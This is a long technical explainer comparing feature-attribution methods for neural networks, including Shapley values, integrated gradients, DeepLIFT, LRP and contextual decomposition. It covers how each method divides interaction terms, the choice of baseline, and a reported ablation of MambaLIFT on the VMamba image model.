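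Integrated gradients uses mathematics that Aumann and Shapley (1968) developed in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I* for games with infinitely many players, none of whom matters individually. Ancona and colleagues question how well that assumption fits models with a limited number of features, where a single feature may matter a great deal.

Both methods also evaluate the network on artificial inputs. With a black baseline, integrated gradients use darkened copies of the image, while Shapley values use patchworks of real and black pixels. Sundararajan and Najmi think the patchworks are probably less realistic, which could distort the scores if the network gives strange outputs for unfamiliar images.

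### How both methods can be unique

Theorems show that Shapley values and integrated gradients are each the only method with certain desirable properties. These theorems are compatible because they apply to different objects or assume different axioms.

Shapley's 1953 theorem is about games, which specify only the payoff for each set of players. The functions x₁·x₂ and x₁·x₂² produce the same game in the example above, because each outputs 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. Any method that uses only the game must give both functions the same scores, so the difference in exponents cannot affect the scores. Integrated gradients uses information about the function between the baseline and the input, which the game does not include.

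Sundararajan and colleagues prove that integrated gradients is the only symmetric method among methods that follow a single path from baseline to input. The theorem doesn't cover Shapley values, because they average over n! paths that each switch on one feature at a time. They note that Shapley values would satisfy the same axioms if such averages were allowed.

Sundararajan and Najmi compare the two methods directly by stating axioms for functions of continuous features. In that setting, infinitely many methods satisfy efficiency, the dummy axiom, linearity and symmetry. The paper adds a requirement that a feature's units must not matter, so that a temperature gets the same score in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. Both methods satisfy this. One further axiom then decides between them, apart from some technical conditions:

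- **Demand monotonicity** selects Shapley values. If the output never falls when a feature increases, increasing that feature must not lower its score.
- **Proportionality** selects integrated gradients. If the function depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the scores must be proportional to the features' values.

Each method violates the axiom that singles out the other. The Shapley scores of 170 and 46 are not in the 5 to 1 ratio that the axiom for integrated gradients requires. Integrated gradients violate demand monotonicity when the function is the minimum of two inputs. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0.9, x₂ is the smaller input and gets the full 0.9. Raising x₂ to 3 increases the output to 1 but reduces the score of x₂ to zero.

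Choosing a method by its uniqueness theorem therefore requires choosing between axioms, and a person with no firm view on demand monotonicity or proportionality gains little from knowing that one of them leads to a single method.

### What an absent feature means

A model does not come with a game attached. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, stress that someone has to define v first, by deciding what the model receives in place of the absent features. Three versions are common:

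- **Baseline:** v(S) is the output with absent features at fixed baseline values.
- **Marginal, or interventional:** v(S) is the average output when the absent features take their values from randomly chosen data points, whatever the present features are.
- **Conditional:** v(S) is the average output over data points that agree with the actual input on the features in S.

Sarpong and Commey call this choice often the most consequential one in Shapley methods. It changes the interaction term before any rule divides that term. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a model that multiplies two features, each either 0 or 1. The two features are always equal in the data, and half of the cases are (1, 1). The table shows the game for the input (1, 1). It also includes another version, the product of marginals, which draws each absent feature independently of the others.

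| Version | v, neither present | v, one present | v, both present | I | Each feature's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Product of marginals | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

In the baseline game, the features only work together. In the conditional game, they are redundant, because either one reveals the other, and the interaction term is negative. The model and the input are the same in every row. (For games like these, where the output with no features present isn't zero, the scores divide the difference from that output.)

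A single baseline can be arbitrary. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model that uses a person's sex, with a baseline of zero. A man's sex gets a score of 0 if male is coded as 0, but −10 in an equivalent model that codes male as 1. Using the average input as the baseline removes this problem, but the average of a two-valued feature may be a value that no one has. A well-chosen baseline can still be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest explaining a refused loan with a baseline that has the applicant's own age, so that only things the applicant can change get credit.

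The marginal version averages the baseline scores over many baselines, and DeepSHAP approximates this average. The marginal version is also called interventional, which here means changing the model's input values rather than anything in the world.

The conditional version can credit features that the model ignores. In another example by Sundararajan and Najmi, a model outputs y² and never uses x. Nearly all data points have x = 1 and y equal to 1 or 2, but in one rare case both are 5. The output there is 25, about 22.5 above average. The marginal version gives x nothing, but the conditional version gives x and y 11.25 each because x = 5 implies y = 5.

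Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a real model, a linear model of diabetes progression that gave seven of its ten features a weight of zero. The conditional version still assigned those seven features nonzero scores. If every feature value in the data is unique, any one feature identifies the patient, so all features get equal scores whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data is enough to cause this. Grouping similar patients together reduces the problem, but the scores then depend on how similar patients must be to share a group.

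These scores measure the information that features carry. Someone who wants to know how a network combined its inputs needs the baseline or marginal version. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional version. Because that version is hard to compute, they suggest treating the features as independent, which turns it into the marginal version. If the model is also assumed to be linear, this reduces to a single baseline, the average input. Their uniqueness result, with symmetry restored, holds separately for each of these games, so it gives no reason to choose one over another.

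### The cost of exact values

An exact Shapley calculation needs the model's output for all 2ⁿ sets of features, which is about a million runs for 20 features. Ancona and colleagues put the practical limit at 20 to 25. A 100-by-100-pixel image has 10,000 features if each pixel counts as one, so even adding them one at a time in a single random order takes about 10,000 runs. Integrated gradients usually needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations, each of which covers all features at once. Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear.

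Several methods reduce the computation without chaining scores from unit to unit. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP runs the model on a sample of feature sets and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs. With the right weights and all possible sets, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. Ancona and colleagues consider random sets of each possible size and pass the mean and variance of every unit's value through the network, once with the feature being scored and once without it. Averaging the differences in output over all sizes gives an approximate Shapley value, and the number of passes grows only polynomially with the number of features.

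For integrated gradients, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture—Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann—Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, instead change the network, building it entirely from polynomial operations for graph data such as molecules. The slopes along the path are then polynomials, so a fixed number of points gives their exact average. A network with four nonlinear blocks needs eight points, and the number doubles with each further block. The guarantee doesn't apply to networks with ReLU units.

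DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation take even less compute because they need only one backward pass. This is a strong reason to use them when an image has thousands of pixels and each needs a score.

The argument about computation is much weaker when the question is about one group. With the group and its complement as the only players, the exact baseline Shapley value takes four runs of the model, and the runs on the actual input and on the baseline can be reused for every other group. Contextual decomposition also needs a separate pass for each phrase, so computation alone is no reason to prefer its averaged split to the whole-model value. A better reason would be to avoid running the network on an incomplete sentence, which may be unlike anything in its training data. But the averaged split can pass impossible values to later layers, such as the −1 from a ReLU in the two-unit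 example.

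## An experiment that changes only the allocation rule

One can measure how much the allocation rule matters in a working image classifier by changing only that rule. Jintu Kakati and Niladri Puhan did this in *MambaLIFT*, a November 2026 paper on VMamba, an image version of the Mamba network. Their method extends DeepLIFT, which was not designed for products. For a chosen class, their method explains how much higher the logit (the network's raw score for that class) is for the actual image than for a baseline image.

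### Writing a patch into memory

The network in *VMamba* (2024) turns an image into a grid of patches and scans the grid along four routes, by rows and by columns. Each scan keeps a memory, h, and updates it at every patch:

hₜ = Āₜhₜ₋₁ + τₜBₜuₜ

The first term is what remains of the old memory. The second, called the injection, adds the new patch. In this term, u is the patch's features, B is how strongly the network writes them into memory, and τ is a step size. The step size appears because the formula comes from a continuous-time model, in which the memory receives new content at the rate B × u for a duration τ. It also determines Ā, since a longer step erases more of the old memory.

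Earlier networks of this type fix B and τ after training, so their injection is linear in u. Mamba and VMamba compute B and τ from the patch, so the injection is a product of three quantities that all change with the input. MambaLIFT lets all three vary, so it needs a rule for their interactions, whereas MambaLRP holds B and τ constant.

### Seven terms to share

Let a, b and c be the three factors, with baseline values a₀, b₀ and c₀ and changes Δa, Δb and Δc. The change in their product has seven terms:

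- **Solo effects:** b₀c₀Δa + a₀c₀Δb + a₀b₀Δc
- **Pairwise interactions:** c₀ΔaΔb + b₀ΔaΔc + a₀ΔbΔc
- **Triple interaction:** ΔaΔbΔc

MambaLIFT's symmetric rule gives each factor its solo effect, half of each pairwise term it appears in, and a third of the triple term. The score for a is therefore

b₀c₀Δa + ½c₀ΔaΔb + ½b₀ΔaΔc + ⅓ΔaΔbΔc.

These are the Shapley values of the three factors in this one product, though the finished map is not a Shapley attribution of the whole network.

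Kakati and Puhan compare this rule with three alternatives. A nested rule first treats two factors as one, splits the interaction equally between that pair and the third factor, and then divides the pair's score in the same way. A sequential rule changes the factors one at a time and credits each with the change it causes, so interactions go to whichever factor changes last. The first-order rule drops the interactions.

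Suppose the baseline value of every factor is 1, and the actual values are τ = 2, B = 3 and u = 4. The product rises from 1 to 24, an increase of 23. The solo effects are 1, 2 and 3, the pairwise terms add up to 11, and the triple term is 6.

| Rule | τ | B | u | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 5.5 | 8 | 9.5 | 23 |
| Nested, (τB)u | 5 | 7.5 | 10.5 | 23 |
| Nested, τ(Bu) | 6.5 | 7.5 | 9 | 23 |
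| Nested, (τu)B | 5 | 9 | 9 | 23 |
| Sequential, τ then B then u | 1 | 4 | 18 | 23 |
| Sequential, u then B then τ | 12 | 8 | 3 | 23 |
| First-order only | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The nested scores are close to the symmetric ones because both kinds of rule halve the pairwise terms and differ only in how they divide the triple term. A nested rule gives half of the triple term to the factor outside the pair and a quarter to each factor in the pair. The average of the three nested results equals the symmetric result. The sequential rules also divide the pairwise terms differently, and here they reverse the order of τ and u.

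### How far the maps moved

The main ablation used VMamba-T, the smallest version of the network, and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Kakati and Puhan kept the trained network, the baselines and every other rule the same, and compared each new map with the original. The table gives the rank correlation between the two maps and the overlap between their top 10% of pixels. The overlap is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in either, so two random selections would score about 0.05. The last two rows cover a different product, Āₜhₜ₋₁, which carries the old memory forward.

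| Change | Sum as a share of the logit difference | Rank correlation | Top-10% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection: nested rules | 1 | 0.995 to 0.997 | 0.92 to 0.94 |
| Injection: sequential, τ then B then u | 1 | 0.825 | 0.61 |
| Injection: sequential, u then B then τ | 1 | 0.849 | 0.63 |
| Injection: first-order only | −0.007 | 0.151 | 0.28 |
| Memory: old memory gets the whole interaction | 1 | 0.937 | 0.74 |
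| Memory: old memory gets none of it | 1 | 0.542 | 0.42 |

All the complete variants explain the same logit difference, but their maps range from almost identical to clearly different. Without the interactions, the scores sum to nearly zero. This doesn't mean interactions make up the entire output, because positive and negative scores can cancel and the omission affects all 14 blocks of the network.

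The injection may be a fairly mild test of allocation rules. VMamba computes τ, B and u from the same patch's features, so all their credit returns to that patch however the rule divides it. The rule only changes how the credit is spread over the patch's internal channels, and earlier layers then carry it to different pixels. The memory product is closer to the case of a feature group and its complement, because one factor depends on the current patch and the other on patches the scan has already passed. The rule therefore moves credit directly between parts of the image. In terms of λ, the original rule gives the old memory ½ of the interaction, and the two variants give it 1 and 0. The effect accumulates because credit for an early patch passes through this product at every later step.

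Changing the baseline moved the maps further still. Kakati and Puhan compared the map for a mean-colour baseline with the maps for seven others:

| Baseline | Average logit difference | Rank correlation with mean colour |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 8.94 | 1 |
| Black | 8.93 | 0.11 |
| White | 8.98 | 0.22 |
| Slightly blurred image | 5.28 | 0.11 |
| Moderately blurred image | 7.76 | 0.19 |
| Heavily blurred image | 8.53 | 0.30 |
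| Random noise | 8.95 | 0.26 |
| Average over four noise images | 8.95 | 0.39 |

The highest of these correlations, 0.39, is below the 0.542 for the most disruptive complete rule. The black, white and noise baselines leave almost the same average amount to explain as the mean-colour baseline, so the size of the total can't be used to detect that the map has changed.

The two comparisons used different settings. The allocation tests averaged over four noise baselines and set the coefficient of LRP's γ-rule in the convolutions to 0.15, while the baseline test set it to zero. Averaging may have made the maps in the allocation tests more alike. But the gap between their results is wide, especially for the injection, where every complete rule stayed above 0.82. For this product, the choice of baseline mattered more than the rule for dividing the interaction.

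### What the ablation leaves open

The experiment varied the rules for products and kept DeepLIFT's Rescale rule for every activation function. It therefore gives no direct evidence about how much a map would change if RevealCancel or contextual decomposition's averaged split replaced Rescale. Those rules can produce very different attributions, as in example B.

It also covers only one family of networks. To make VMamba faster, its designers removed the output gate that other Mamba networks have and reduced the memory from 16 numbers per channel to one. Kakati and Puhan write that gated versions and larger memories still need testing.

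The ablation also doesn't show which map is best, since it measures only the maps' distance from the symmetric rule's map. Two earlier studies changed the rule for a gate product and measured quality, but their results for equal splits conflict. In the LSTM addition test in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, giving half the relevance to the gate lowered the correlations with the two numbers from almost 1 to 0.29 and 0.51. On film reviews, deleting the words that the equal split ranked highest did no more damage than deleting random words. In the MambaLRP test by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, however, the equal split performed better than the rule that gives the gate no relevance. One possible reason is that an LSTM's gate is always between 0 and 1, while Mamba's gate can take large values and so may carry information of its own.

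### Relevance and the effect of a reset

MambaLIFT also scores mechanisms inside the network, such as the memory or the selection parameters τ, B and C (C controls how the memory is read out). Kakati and Puhan tested these scores by resetting one mechanism in one block to its baseline value, running the rest of the network as usual, and measuring how far the logit fell. They correlated the fall with the mechanism's relevance score.

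| Mechanism | Noise baselines | Mean colour | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch features entering the memory | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Patch features bypassing the memory | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Selection parameters | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| Memory | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| Whole scanning branch | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

The correlations are weak at best, and for memory and selection they are slightly negative. When the researchers reset the memory in every block at once, for 250 images, MambaLIFT got even the direction of the effect wrong for two of the three baselines. With noise baselines, it credited memory with 30% of the logit difference, but resetting the memory raised the logit by 29% of that difference. With a mean-colour baseline, the credit was 10% of the difference and the logit rose by 25% of it. With a blurred baseline, the credit was 56% and the logit fell by 15% of the difference.

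A programming error is unlikely to explain the mismatch. The sums were correct to about 15 digits at all 138 points checked in the network. Correct sums don't rule out every error, because one of the four errors that Kakati and Puhan introduced on purpose, a wrong derivative in an activation function, left every sum correct. They caught it by checking that the scores approach the ordinary gradient when the baseline is very close to the image. In that limit, with the γ-rule switched off, mechanism relevance and the effect of a reset also agreed to within about 0.1%. The mismatch therefore appears when the changes are large enough for interactions to matter.

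Some mismatch is unavoidable because a reset, like leave-one-out, removes the whole interaction term. If a mechanism has a solo effect of 3 and an interaction term of −4 with the rest of the network, an equal split gives it 3 − 2 = 1, but removing it raises the output by 1. Reset effects are also not additive. The effect of resetting the whole scanning branch differed by 0.54 to 0.93 logits from the sum of the effects of resetting its content, bypass and selection parts separately.

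Relevance may still match interventions well in other networks. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP's scores for layer outputs with measured interventions in eight language models. The correlations were 0.77 to 0.99 in seven models and 0.55 to 0.62 in the eighth, Qwen2-7B. The simpler gradient-based approximation varies even more. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested it on two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The approximation's rank correlation with the real effects was 0.97 in one model and 0.10 in the other. Anyone who uses relevance to predict an intervention's effect therefore has to check the match for the particular model and components.

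### Replacing pixels

Kakati and Puhan also compared MambaLIFT with other methods on 1,000 separate images. They used the same kind of removal test as the AttnLRP and MambaLRP papers, replacing pixels with the mean colour. Higher scores are better.

| Method | VMamba-T | VMamba-B (larger) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| Integrated gradients, mean-colour baseline | 0.42 | 0.49 |
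| Integrated gradients, four noise baselines | 2.54 | 2.68 |
| MambaLRP | 3.88 | 3.72 |
| MambaLIFT | 4.16 | 3.81 |

MambaLIFT's lead over MambaLRP is statistically significant on both networks but small on the larger one. The lead nearly disappeared when the researchers instead replaced pixels with a blurred version of the image, with 95% confidence intervals for the difference of 0.003 to 0.118 on VMamba-T and −0.029 to 0.087 on VMamba-B. MambaLIFT was also much slower, taking 3.2 seconds per image on VMamba-T compared with 0.06 for MambaLRP, partly because it used higher numerical precision.

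We can learn little about the three-factor rule from this comparison, because the two methods differ in several other ways. The γ-rule in the convolutions had a larger influence on the scores. On the images used for choosing settings, raising its coefficient from 0 to 0.15 increased MambaLIFT's score from 2.79 to 4.10 with noise baselines and from 2.05 to 3.75 with a mean-colour baseline. A convolution is linear and has no interaction to divide, so this gain came from departing from the standard attribution for linear steps.

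With the coefficient at 0.15, MambaLIFT scored about 3.75 with either a mean-colour or a blurred baseline, although the maps for such baselines had correlated only weakly when the coefficient was zero, so very different maps may score equally well on this test. Integrated gradients depended much more on the baseline, as the table shows. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports similar sensitivity for another image network, where integrated gradients scored 0.156 on a related test with a zero baseline, 0.272 with the mean colour and 0.304 with a blurred image.

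The choice of replacement can determine which attribution method scores best even when the model has no interactions. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion are all optimal for a linear model if the test replaces pixels with zeros. If the test adds random noise to the pixels instead, the plain gradient is optimal.

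## How the rules compare on the same interaction

The table below lists the scores for the three ReLU examples. Each pair gives the group's score, then the complement's. A dash means that no single λ fits, because the rule counts the interaction twice or because a bias or stabiliser absorbs part of the output.

| Rule | A | λ | B | λ | C | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 1, −2 | – | 0, −3 | – | 1, 1 | – |
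| Averaged split; Shapley value with two players | 2, −1 | ½ | 1.5, −1.5 | ½ | 0.5, 0.5 | ½ |
| Contextual decomposition, image rule | 3, −2 | 0 | 3, −3 | 0 | 0.25, 0.75 | ¼ |
| Rescale; integrated gradients | 3, −2 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0.25, 0.75 | ¼ |
| RevealCancel | 2, −1 | ½ | 1.5, −1.5 | ½ | 0.25, 0.75 | ¼ |
| CAFE, c = 1 | 3, −2 | 0 | 3, −3 | 0 | 1, 3 (bias −3) | – |
| LRP, basic rule | 3, −2 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 3 (bias −3) | – |
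| LRP, ε-rule, ε = 1 | 1.5, −1 | – | 0, 0 | 1 | 0.5, 1.5 (bias −1.5) | – |
| LRP, γ-rule, k = 0.25 | 2.14, −1.14 | 0.43 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0.63, 1.88 (bias −1.5) | – |
| LRP, α–β rule, p = 1, q = 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0.25, 0.75 | ¼ |
| LRP, α–β rule, p = 2, q = −1 | 2, −1 | ½ | 0, 0 | 1 | 0.5, 1.5 (bias −1) | – |

SCD and SOC are missing because their scores depend on the contexts that a language model writes.

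Only the averaged split and the two-player Shapley value divide the interaction equally in all three examples. RevealCancel matches them only in A and B, where the parts have opposite signs.

Rescale and integrated gradients divide the interaction between the group and its complement in proportion to each one's input, so all of it goes to the complement in A and to the group in B.

The image rule gives the whole interaction to the complement whenever there is no bias, and so does CAFE with c = 1. LRP with p = 1 gives it to the group in A and B, but only because the group is the positive side. If the complement were positive and the group negative, the complement would get it.

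In C, five rules give 0.25 and 0.75, though they calculate these values differently. When both parts are positive and the bias is negative, each of these rules divides an active unit's output in the ratio of β to γ.

One example is therefore not enough to identify a rule. Rescale and the image rule give the same score in A and C but differ by 3 in B. Only the two pairs of rules that share a row agree in all three examples, and even the rules within each pair can give different scores once one nonlinear unit feeds another. The rules also disagree most where the parts cancel. Among the rules with a λ, the group's score ranges from 1 to 3 in A and from 0 to 3 in B, but only from 0.25 to 0.5 in C.

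### A score as a weighted sum of terms

Deng and colleagues use the Taylor expansion to put fourteen attribution methods into one formula. The expansion rewrites a smooth function as a sum of terms, each a constant times powers of the features' distances from the baseline. With a baseline of zero, the polynomial x₁ + x₁·x₂² is its own expansion. The first term, x₁, is part of that feature's solo effect, and the second, x₁·x₂², is an interaction because it involves two features.

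The terms that contain exactly the features in a given set add up to that set's surplus, as defined in cooperative game theory. For two features, this surplus is the interaction term I. The expansion therefore splits I into smaller terms, and a method can treat each one differently. An attribution score is a weighted sum of the terms, and the method determines the weights.

To compare integrated gradients with Shapley values, Deng and colleagues use the term x₁²·x₂·x₃². The other methods' weights for it also follow from their formulas. RevealCancel and LRP's α–β rule sort inputs by sign, so suppose that x₁ and x₂ raise a unit's sum and x₃ lowers it. Each feature then gets the following fraction of the term:

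| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Shapley value; Deep SHAP | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients; Rescale | 2/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 1 |
| RevealCancel | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| LRP, α–β rule, p = 1, q = 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| LRP, α–β rule, p = 2, q = −1 | 4/3 | 2/3 | −1 | 1 |

Shapley values split an interaction term equally among its inputs, while integrated gradients and Rescale split it in proportion to the inputs' exponents. RevealCancel also splits it in proportion to the exponents if the inputs are all positive or all negative. If the term has both, RevealCancel first gives half to the positive inputs and half to the negative ones, then splits each half in proportion to the exponents. LRP gives the fraction p to the positive inputs and q to the negative ones, and splits each share the same way.

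The weights for Rescale, RevealCancel, Deep SHAP and LRP apply to one layer at a time. Chaining layers can produce different weights for the whole network, as when one feature in a product of three received ½ and the other two received ¼ each. "Deep SHAP" here means a rule that computes the exact Shapley values of each unit's inputs. Chen and colleagues' DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT scores over many baselines and has different weights.

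The polynomial x₁ + x₁·x₂² shows how the weights become scores. With x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the terms are 2 and 18, so the output is 20.

| Method | Share of the 18 for x₁ | Share for x₂ | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 18 | 18 | 20 | 18 | 38 |
| Shapley value | 9 | 9 | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| Integrated gradients | 6 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 20 |

All three methods assign the solo term of 2 to x₁. Shapley values rank x₁ above x₂ and integrated gradients rank it below x₂ only because the two methods divide the interaction term differently.

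Integrated gradients and Shapley values would agree if the interaction were x₁·x₂, since both features then have an exponent of 1 and splitting by exponent gives equal shares. Deng and colleagues compared the scores their formulas predict with the real scores for seven methods, on polynomials and on small networks with sigmoid units. The average error was at most 2.69%. But they computed only first- and second-order terms, because a network has far too many terms to list. Every second-order interaction has the form x₁·x₂, so the comparison could not have detected a mistake in the weights that distinguish the two methods, and the support for those weights comes from the proofs.

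### Three principles for dividing the terms

Deng and colleagues propose three principles for a faithful attribution:

- **Low approximation error:** the scores should account for nearly all of the terms. According to the paper, gradient times input, LRP's ε-rule and Grad-CAM (a method that weights an image network's internal feature maps by their gradients) fail because they use only first-order terms.
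- **No allocation to unrelated features:** a feature should get nothing from a term that does not contain it. LRP's α–β rule fails, and so does removing a whole image patch and crediting every pixel in it with the full change.
- **Complete allocation:** the shares of each term should sum to that term. Removal fails, whether one removes single features or patches, and whether one uses a single replacement value or averages over several.

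LRP's failure is easiest to see in a unit that squares its input. If the group contributes 3 to the input and the complement contributes −2, the output is 1, which is the sum of 9 from the group alone, 4 from the complement alone and −12 from their interaction. LRP with p = 1 gives the group the whole output, including the 4 that comes from the complement alone. Rescale and the averaged split both give the group 3 and the complement −2, which is each side's effect alone plus half of the interaction.

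The assessment of gradient times input depends on the point around which the function is expanded. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the account, expands it around the actual input, where the method consists of the first-order terms. The later version expands around the baseline, where gradient times input multiplies every term by the feature's exponent. For the polynomial above, it gives 20 to x₁ and 36 to x₂, a total of 56. It includes every term but counts many of them more than once, so its fault is incomplete allocation rather than approximation error.

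Six of the fourteen methods satisfy all three principles: Shapley values, Deep SHAP, integrated gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over baselines, Rescale, and RevealCancel. Rescale and RevealCancel still disagree sharply in example B, because the principles require a method to divide each term fully among that term's own features but don't specify the proportions.

Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a method can satisfy the principles without being ideal. In their tests, methods that satisfied all three were usually better than the others at predicting the effect of altering the input, and slightly better on average at locating the main object in a photograph. Because they grouped the methods by the number of principles satisfied, these results give little guidance for choosing among the six.

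They suggest that Shapley values may suit image classification better, because integrated gradients tend to favour bright pixels. With a black baseline, terms that contain a high power of a bright pixel tend to be large, and integrated gradients assign most of each such term to that pixel, although the weights depend on the exponents and not on brightness.

### The problem with ReLU

ReLU has no derivative at zero, so it has no Taylor expansion there, and the baseline sum in examples A and B is exactly zero. In example C the baseline sum is −3, where an expansion exists. But ReLU is flat around −3, so every term is zero and the expansion gives an output of 0, while the unit outputs 1. A Taylor expansion describes a function by its behaviour near one point, and all of ReLU's interactions come from its bend at zero, which may not be near that point.

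In a footnote, Deng and colleagues propose using softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU, to gain insight into ReLU networks. They left ReLU networks out of the numerical check because jumps in the gradient could cause large errors.

In example A, replacing ReLU with ordinary softplus changes the interaction term from −2 to −1.17, while a version ten times as sharp gives −1.93. However, sharpening softplus to approximate ReLU more closely shrinks the range in which its expansion around zero converges. The expansion converges for sums between about −3.14 and 3.14 with ordinary softplus, but only between about −0.31 and 0.31 with the sharper version. For sigmoid units, it converges over the same range as for ordinary softplus.

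Removal and Shapley values give the same weight to all terms that contain the same features, so one can apply their weights directly to each feature set's surplus, which exists for any function, including ReLU. Only weights that depend on exponents require expanding the function into individual terms.

### Pure interactions

*Distributing Synergy Functions* bases its account on these surpluses and treats each one as a function of the input rather than a single number. It defines a pure interaction of a set of features as a function that depends on exactly those features and is zero whenever any of them is at its baseline. With a baseline of zero, x₁·x₂² is a pure interaction of x₁ and x₂, but x₁ + x₁·x₂² is not, because it equals x₁ when x₂ is zero.

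The main theorem is that, for a fixed baseline, every function is a sum of pure interactions in exactly one way. Single features count as sets of one, so the sum includes their individual effects, and the baseline output is the constant component. The four-term formula for I gives the component for a pair of features. The component for a larger set is the output with only that set present minus the components for all its smaller subsets.

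The function a + b·x₁² + c·sin(x₂) + d·x₁·x₂² splits into its four terms in this way. The theorem doesn't require a smooth function, so it also applies to ReLU networks.

The uniqueness follows from four conditions on a method that gives every set of features its own score:

- **Completeness:** this now applies to the scores of all sets together.
- **Null feature:** a set gets zero if it contains a feature that never affects the function.
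- **Limited linearity:** suppose the method finds no interaction within a set for some function. Adding that function to another one must not change the set's score.
- **Baseline test:** if the function is constant whenever all features outside a set are at their baselines, the set gets zero.

Integrated Hessians, a method that scores pairs of features by applying integrated gradients twice, fails a version of the baseline test. For the function x₁·x₂, it gives half of the output to the pair and a quarter to each feature alone, although neither feature changes the output by itself. The pair's score is supposed to measure the interaction, but it misses half of it.

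Attribution methods for single features must also divide the pure interactions, and the paper characterises the methods by how they do this. The Shapley value is the only linear method that divides each set's pure interaction equally among the set's members. The result for integrated gradients covers only analytic functions, which are smooth functions that match their Taylor expansion near every point. For these functions, integrated gradients is the only linear method that divides each Taylor term according to its exponents and also satisfies a continuity condition. The condition requires the scores for a function's Taylor approximations to approach the scores for the function itself as more terms are included.

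This second result relies mainly on linearity and continuity. For these functions, any method that has both properties is fully determined by how it divides single terms such as x₁·x₂².

The theorems assume a rule for dividing interaction terms, either "divide equally" or "divide by exponent", and show that each rule extends to more complicated functions in only one way. They give no reason to prefer one rule, and according to the paper, a single best method is improbable.

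Networks with ReLU or max steps are not analytic, and the paper also proposes replacing these steps with smooth approximations. The restriction to analytic functions matters in practice for integrated gradients. For example, a function might return the larger of two inputs, both of which move together from 0 to 1. The inputs are equal along the whole path, and the function bends wherever they are equal, so the gradient that the method needs doesn't exist at any point on the path. The pure interaction is still well defined. Each input alone raises the output to 1, and so do both together, so the interaction term is −1. Splitting it equally leaves each input with 1 − ½ = ½.

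This comparison leaves out methods that use a network's internal structure, so it covers DeepLIFT, LRP and contextual decomposition only if one treats a single unit as the whole function.

Some methods avoid dividing an interaction between two features by giving the pair its own score. The Shapley–Taylor index of Dhamdhere and colleagues scores sets of features up to a chosen size, but it must still divide interactions that involve more features. If pairs are the largest sets allowed, the index divides x₁²·x₂·x₃² equally among the three pairs. Sum of Powers, a method from *Distributing Synergy Functions*, uses the exponents instead and gives 40% to the pair of x₁ and x₃ and 30% to each of the others.

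### How the choice of removal defines the interaction

The split into pure interactions is unique only because the baseline is already fixed. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, drop that assumption and allow any way of removing features, provided that the model's output no longer depends on the removed features and that removing nothing leaves the model unchanged. Substituting a baseline value, averaging over the data, and training a new model without the features all meet these requirements.

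Each way of removing features produces a decomposition of the model by the same recipe as before. For a set S, the part is

g(S) = [model with all features outside S removed] − Σ g(T), summed over all smaller subsets T of S.

Gevaert and Saeys call this the canonical additive decomposition. The parts always sum to the model's output, and each depends only on its own features.

They also prove the converse, that every decomposition with these two properties comes from some way of removing features. Starting from the decomposition, one can define removing a feature as deleting every part that involves it and adding up the rest. Choosing how to remove features therefore determines what counts as an interaction, and vice versa.

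Example A shows the effect on a single unit. With a baseline of zero for both sides, I is −2. Now suppose that an absent complement means an average over γ = −2, 0 and 2, while an absent group still means β = 0. The output is ⅔ with neither side present, 3 with only the group, 0 with only the complement and 1 with both. The interaction term is 1 − 3 − 0 + ⅔ = −4/3. An equal split now gives the group 5/3 instead of 2 and the complement −4/3 instead of −1. The unit, the input and the allocation rule are all unchanged. (The scores sum to ⅓ because the output with neither side present is now ⅔.)

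Removal can create an interaction even in a model that uses only one feature. Gevaert and Saeys take the model f = x₁ and data in which x₂ always equals x₁ and both features average zero. Under conditional removal, knowing x₂ reveals x₁, so the decomposition contains x₁ for the first feature, x₂ for the second and −x₁ for the pair. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, each feature has a solo effect of 1 and the interaction is −1, so an equal split gives each feature ½. If removed features are instead set to a baseline of zero, the decomposition contains only x₁.

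Marginal removal can change the size of a real interaction, although it doesn't create a false one here. For the model x₁ + x₂ + x₁·x₂, with both features averaging zero, the interaction is x₁·x₂ plus the average of that product over the data. If the average product is 0.5, the interaction at x₁ = x₂ = 1 is 1.5, compared with 1 under a zero baseline.

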